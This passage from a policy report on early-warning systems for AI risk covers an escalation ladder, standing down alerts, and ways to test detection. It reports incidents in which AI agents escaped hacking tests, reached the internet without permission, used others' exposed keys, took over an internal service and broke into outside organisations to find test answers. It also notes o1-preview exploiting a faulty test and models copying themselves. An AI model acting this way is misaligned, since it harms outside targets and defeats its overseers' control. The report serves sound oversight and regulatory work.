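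Governments can do more to protect likely targets. A cyber security agency, for example, needs no one's permission to tell hospitals which flaws to repair. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would send each report to one of four working groups, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would be independent of the company concerned and would have a prepared plan, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access. The proposal covers only models that companies use internally, and nobody has tried it, but assigning responders before a warning arrives is sensible for released models too.

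In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would give the US government much more power over frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would leave enough time for a ten-day assessment, a repeat of the important tests and a decision.

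David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new competitor can. But the duties would also bind Anthropic, and a company that only cared about keeping rivals out would be unlikely to want an official who can block a training run. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture by applying the duties only to the most capable models and keeping the companies' staff out of decisions about competitors.

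Voluntary restraint looks like a weak substitute. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, December 2026).

### An escalation ladder

The ladder below is for a safety institute that assesses warnings and an official who can restrict models. It assumes a law that gives the official this power, and today only the EU comes close to having such a law. The deadlines are judgements, chosen to fit well inside the 14 weeks.

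| Level | When it applies | Who receives the warning | Deadline | What happens if nobody decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | One unchecked but worrying report | A named tester | 30 days to test it | A senior official must order the test or close the signal in writing | The tester finds no support for it |
| 2. Notice | A credible test, or several independent reports | The developer and the regulators of likely targets | 10 working days to act or give reasons | The institute warns the likely targets | After 90 days, unless someone renews it |
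| 3. Alert | A second team has confirmed a serious danger, or one credible test points to more than 50 deaths | The official who can restrict the model, the security agencies concerned and partner institutes abroad | 72 hours to act or give reasons | The developer delays release, or limits access to vetted customers, for 14 days | After 14 days, unless the official renews it with reasons |
| 4. Emergency | Serious harm has begun or is likely within days | The same people, the government's crisis centre and the developer's duty officer | One hour to acknowledge, 24 hours to decide | The developer switches off the dangerous function for 72 hours | After 72 hours, unless the official renews it with reasons |

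A signal that passes through the first three levels and uses all the time allowed takes about 47 days. If the cost of the dangerous task falls 13-fold a year, it would drop by 28% in that time. Serious signals should skip levels, because an emergency that had to start at level 1 would be over before anyone with the power to act heard of it.

What happens by default when officials don't respond matters most. Under Article 22, an authority that never answers breaks a rule, but the product stays on sale. On this ladder, silence leads to a temporary measure, so officials have a reason to read the warning. An official who thinks the measure is unnecessary can prevent it by signing a refusal. The refusal should name the evidence the official rejects, the result that would change the decision and a date for reviewing it. Otherwise, officials could reuse the same paragraph every time.

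Each warning needs one named recipient and a deputy who takes over if the recipient does not acknowledge it. Other bodies get copies for information. Nestlé traced the toxin to the oil blend on Christmas Eve. There is no evidence that the holidays slowed the recall, but a duty roster takes little effort to maintain. Company reporting deadlines are useful only if someone is on duty to receive the report.

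The hypothetical virus signal from earlier would start at level 3 because it is based on one credible test. If the official does not respond within 72 hours, the 14-day hold would barely affect the developer, because the release is still four months away. Assessors can finish their ten-day study within the hold. If they find that the safeguards fail, they send a new alert, and the official again has 72 hours to block the release or explain why not.

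The hypothetical open model is harder to deal with because no official can recall it. The default response therefore has to come from the people who protect the targets. Security agencies would warn small organisations, send them the fixes and offer help to those without technical staff.

Developers will object that they could lose two weeks of sales because an official was slow. This cost is real, so the automatic measures are short and developers need a right to a rapid appeal. A court that takes three months to hear a case can't protect a developer from a 14-day restriction. Officials may also let the automatic measures take effect to avoid signing anything. The institute should publish how often this happens, and a minister should have to explain it if it becomes common.

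### Standing down

Systems for raising alarms often have no clear way to end them. RASFF has a basic procedure in which a member can ask to withdraw a notification that proves unfounded, if the country that sent it agrees. This would give the sender too much control in an AI warning system, because people who have raised an alarm may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A second team should review each alert before anyone renews it, against conditions the institute wrote down when it raised the alarm.

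The institute should then tell everyone who received the warning that it no longer applies, through the same channels and just as prominently. If it warned 5,000 clinics but told only the developer that the danger had passed, the clinics would keep paying for precautions they did not need. If the evidence has weakened but not disappeared, the institute can lower the alert by one level.

Ending an alert too early is also a risk. In February 2026, after the large recalls, ECDC and EFSA warned that babies could still fall ill because contaminated formula might remain in homes. Similarly, a developer's fix does not help customers who still run the old version. The institute should therefore end an alert only when few people remain exposed, which may be well after the developer announces a fix.

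## Checking whether the system would catch the next risk

A regulator could build everything described so far and still not know whether it works. After two decades, EFSA still doesn't know, because it has no measure of the harm it prevents. If a regulator waits for a crisis to find out, any failure could cause serious harm. It can test its system earlier by replaying past events, planting test signals, running crisis exercises and estimating how many incidents it missed.

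### Replaying past events

In a replay, staff choose a past event and a cut-off date, then collect only what a scanner could have known by that date. A panel sorts this material using the normal criteria. The regulator can then see whether the signal would have reached someone able to act, and how long before the harm.

Panel members who recognise a famous event will already know the answer. People from another field may not recognise it, and a language model won't if its training data ends before the event and it has no web access. The file also has to include similar signals that came to nothing, because otherwise a panel could pass by flagging every signal.

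### Agents that left their test environments

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had escaped from a hacking test to look for the test's answers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

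The break-in began on 11 July, so a scanner that relied on public sources would have been at least five days late. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the messages were | 46 |
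| 27 June | A security alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed hacking tests on 7 July | 6 |

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several. That criticism seems fair for 27 June, when the monitoring worked and staff traced the alert to the right test, but they let the test run.

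Outsiders had little chance of catching this. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no user could post about it. The agents did leave files on Hugging Face's site from 26 May, but these would have been hard to tell from ordinary uploads. On 23 June, four weeks after OpenAI's team saw agents reach the internet, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real loss-of-control incident, which was correct based on the public evidence.

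OpenAI's own monitoring, combined with a duty to report, was therefore the source most likely to have caught it. On 26 May, some agents used other people's exposed access keys. Under the 72-hour rule suggested earlier for such cases, a report would have been due by 29 May, 43 days before the break-in. That assumes the team knew about the keys, which is uncertain.

Existing law would probably not have helped. A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether any of the state reporting laws covered the hack.

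The first formal official response appears to be a letter of 31 July, 15 days after the first public signal, in which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. A congressman had already used social media to call for mandatory testing, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, but his post did not commit any institution to anything.

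Other companies' incidents then came to light. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, the first in April, about three months before the public heard of the problem. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. After questions from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed on 18 September that its model had hacked three companies in May. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that the same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in these cases. If a regulator had asked Irregular for its client list on 30 July, it might have learned of Google's incidents up to 50 days sooner.

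OpenAI did a partial replay by running its automatic review system on records from the Hugging Face incident, and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the test covered only runs that OpenAI already knew were bad, so it doesn't show how often the system would flag harmless ones. In Anthropic's review, only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A filter that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,410 false alarms.

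### The RSA factoring record

RSA, a common form of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, reached 862 bits, and on 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to run on graphics chips. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports Weis's view that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

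By the usual estimate for the best known method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number, a common key size today, takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. The new records therefore threaten old keys but not current ones. They also suggest that the earlier record lasted partly because few people had done the necessary programming, which AI agents have now made much easier. The records are therefore more a signal of wider reach than of a new capability.

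The earliest public signal was the record of 3 September. The main official response was already in place, as the US standards agency NIST had barred 1,024-bit keys for new federal signatures after 2013. NIST acted on the trend without waiting for anyone to break such a key, which protected federal agencies more than twelve years before the record. It is not clear when, or whether, any authority responded to the new records, so the lead time for that response is unknown. The records are not known to have harmed anyone.

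A weekly review of the public list of factoring records would have caught this signal. Capability evaluations would probably have missed it, because few give a model many machines to use. The evidence was unusually easy to check, since anyone can multiply the two factors. A regulator could have sent a level 2 notice the same day to organisations that still relied on 1,024-bit keys. Those organisations would have had until 17 September, two days before the next record, to act or give reasons for not acting.

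### Similar signals that came to nothing

Both replays look easy in retrospect. A fair test would mix them with signals like the following, which alarmed people at the time.

| Replay | Signal | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments | September 2024: OpenAI reports that its o1-preview model solved a faulty hacking test by reaching a part of the test system it was not meant to use | It touched no outside system |
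| Test environments | December 2024: researchers at Fudan University report that two open models copied themselves in tests | By June 2026 nobody had confirmed a case outside a test |
| RSA | March 2021: a well-known mathematician, Claus Schnorr, claims that a faster method "destroys" RSA | Nobody used it to set a record |
| RSA | December 2022: Chinese researchers suggest that a quantum computer with 372 qubits could break 2,048-bit keys | Specialists saw no good evidence that the method would work at that size |
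| RSA | October 2024: headlines announce that a quantum computer has broken "military-grade" encryption | The number it factored had 22 bits |

Asking for the factors of a number larger than the current record separates the real RSA signal from the other three without hindsight. For the agents, the best rule is probably to ask whether a model has accessed an outside system without permission. That rule would have dismissed both signals from 2024 and caught the events of 26 May.

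The o1-preview case is debatable, however. It led to no harm for 22 months, but it now looks like an early sign of what happened to Hugging Face. If staff can choose when to judge a signal, they can make almost any record look good or bad. The regulator should set the date for judging each signal in advance, perhaps a year after the signal, and keep that first verdict on record even if it later adds another.

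### Planting test signals

Re-reading a random sample of closed files is a poor way to find rare mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 signals, triage closed 941, including one real risk. If staff re-read 100 of those files, they would have about an 11% chance of picking that one.

Planting signals works better because the regulator knows how many there are. Food laboratories already take such tests. An organiser sends them samples containing a known amount of a contaminant and compares their results. In surprise tests in 2015, undercover teams got mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

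For AI, a small team outside the scanning unit could write 20 realistic signals a year and send them through the normal channels. Some should be hard to catch. The team might split one signal between a company report and a user's post, because the authorities in the Sudan I and horsemeat cases failed to connect their sources. It might send another as a dull technical alert on a Saturday night, to see whether the duty officer stops a test.

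If the unit catches 16 of the 20 planted signals, its measured detection rate is 80%, but with so few signals the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Several years of results would narrow the range. Even a perfect score would show only that the unit catches the kinds of signal the planting team can imagine.

Planted signals can also do damage. A hospital might shut down a useful system because of an invented flaw, or a fake incident might end up in a public database. The team should keep a sealed list of the signals it plants, and a senior official who knows the list should stop each one before a warning goes outside the organisation. The team can postpone the test if the unit is busy with real emergencies.

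### Crisis exercises

EFSA holds at least one crisis simulation a year with the Commission and national authorities, and reviews its procedures for urgent requests every two years (EFSA's *Food incident preparedness and response*). In a 2020 exercise, participants dealt with a fictional foodborne virus similar to the one that causes COVID-19 (Food Safety News' *EFSA holds crisis training with fictional outbreak* (2020)).

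EFSA planned an agroterrorism exercise for 2026, in which an attack disrupts the production and distribution of food and feed. *EFSA External Crisis Preparedness Exercises* (Bottex, Gkrintzali and Pelli, 2025) lists the intended participants as risk assessors, crisis managers and communicators from national authorities, the Commission and EU agencies. Including all three groups is sensible because warnings often fail to pass between them.

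The stated aim was to strengthen the network between these bodies, which almost any well-attended exercise would achieve. The 2025 exercise, on an outbreak of Japanese encephalitis in several countries, had aims that participants could fail to meet. It tested whether contingency plans worked and whether countries could adapt as the scenario changed.

An exercise that opens with a confirmed attack tests the response but not the scanning. To test both, players should first receive a few ambiguous reports, such as reports of a factory breakdown and a late delivery, mixed with irrelevant ones. They should also use their real equipment. ECDC, the EU's disease agency, describes a European exercise on the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen in which experts used the actual EU and WHO warning systems.

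The Institute for Security and Technology ran two discussion exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a frontier developer. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI models could do, and events at OpenAI a year later closely matched that finding. Even when an exercise identifies the right weakness, it may change nothing unless someone is required to fix it.

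An AI regulator could base its own exercise on the summer of 2026:

- **Start without notice.** By the dates in OpenAI's report, the security alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend.
- **Suggest a wrong cause.** Early evidence points to one company, but the fault lies with a contractor that several companies use.
- **Remove a key person.** The named recipient does not answer, so the deputy has to decide.
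- **Include a false alarm.** Players have to withdraw one warning and tell everyone who received it.

Observers should record the time of each step and compare it with the deadlines on the escalation ladder. Each failure then needs an owner, a date for fixing it and a repeat of that part of the exercise. Participants' opinions are less useful, because people can enjoy an exercise they handled badly.

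### Estimating what everyone missed

A regulator can compare two sources to estimate how many incidents neither one recorded. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark and release some fish, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that one source finds 40 incidents in a year, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both. The second source caught 12 of the first source's 40, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, its 30 incidents are 30% of the total:

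total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

seen = 40 + 30 – 12 = 58

missed = 100 – 58 = 42

This assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident in the first is no more or less likely than any other to appear in the second. Sources that copy each other break this assumption. Suppose that the second source adds 12 more incidents by copying them from the first. It now has 42, of which 24 overlap, and the estimate becomes

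total = (40 × 42) / 24 = 70

The system looks much better because the estimated number of missed incidents has fallen from 42 to 12, but the two sources together still contain the same 58 incidents.

Sources can be dependent even if they don't copy from each other. Incident databases that rely on the news will tend to include the same famous cases and miss the same little-publicised ones, which again makes the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if the sources specialise, for example if one covers mostly chatbots and the other mostly coding agents, because few incidents will appear in both.

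The estimate also depends on matching incidents correctly. If staff recognise only eight of the 12 shared incidents because the two sources describe them differently, the estimate rises to 150. Both sources also have to cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. Even if these conditions are met, an overlap of 12 is so small that the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

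The best pair for AI would be users' posts and mandatory company reports, since they depend on different people noticing. The regulator should remove any company report that a post prompted. No pair can account for incidents that could never appear in either source. For example, before July 2026, comparing news reports with users' posts would have given no hint of the break-ins during companies' internal tests. The regulator should therefore state which kinds of incident the estimate covers.

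### What to publish

Outsiders could use five measures to judge the system each year. Staff can improve the results on all five without making anyone safer, so each measure needs a safeguard.

| Measure | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time: median days from the first usable warning to the harm, counted as negative if the warning came later | Choose a convenient "first warning", or leave out the late cases | Outside reviewers set the dates from archived records and include every known case |
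| Share of signals closed on time | Close difficult signals unread, or log many easy ones | Outsiders re-read a random sample and publish how often they disagree |
| Share of warnings acted on or justified | Count a trivial measure as action, reuse the same excuse, or send only warnings that recipients will like | Report actions and refusals separately, and publish the reasons |
| False alarms: number and share of warnings | Warn less often, or never admit that a warning was wrong | Set a date for judging each warning when it goes out |
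| Known misses, including planted signals | Stop looking, or plant easy signals | Publish how many replays and planted signals there were, and let an outside team write them |

False alarms and misses are best reported together, because reducing one usually increases the other. In the example of 1,000 signals, the second check cut false alarms from about 50 to 5 but raised misses from one to about two. A regulator that published only its false alarms would seem to have improved tenfold, and readers would not see the increase in misses.

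The count of known misses needs the most protection from politics. A regulator that runs more replays will find more misses, and a minister may see this as failure and cut its budget. An audit office that reports to parliament could run the replays and set the dates, since it gains nothing from a flattering result. It should judge the regulator partly on whether the same kind of miss happens twice.
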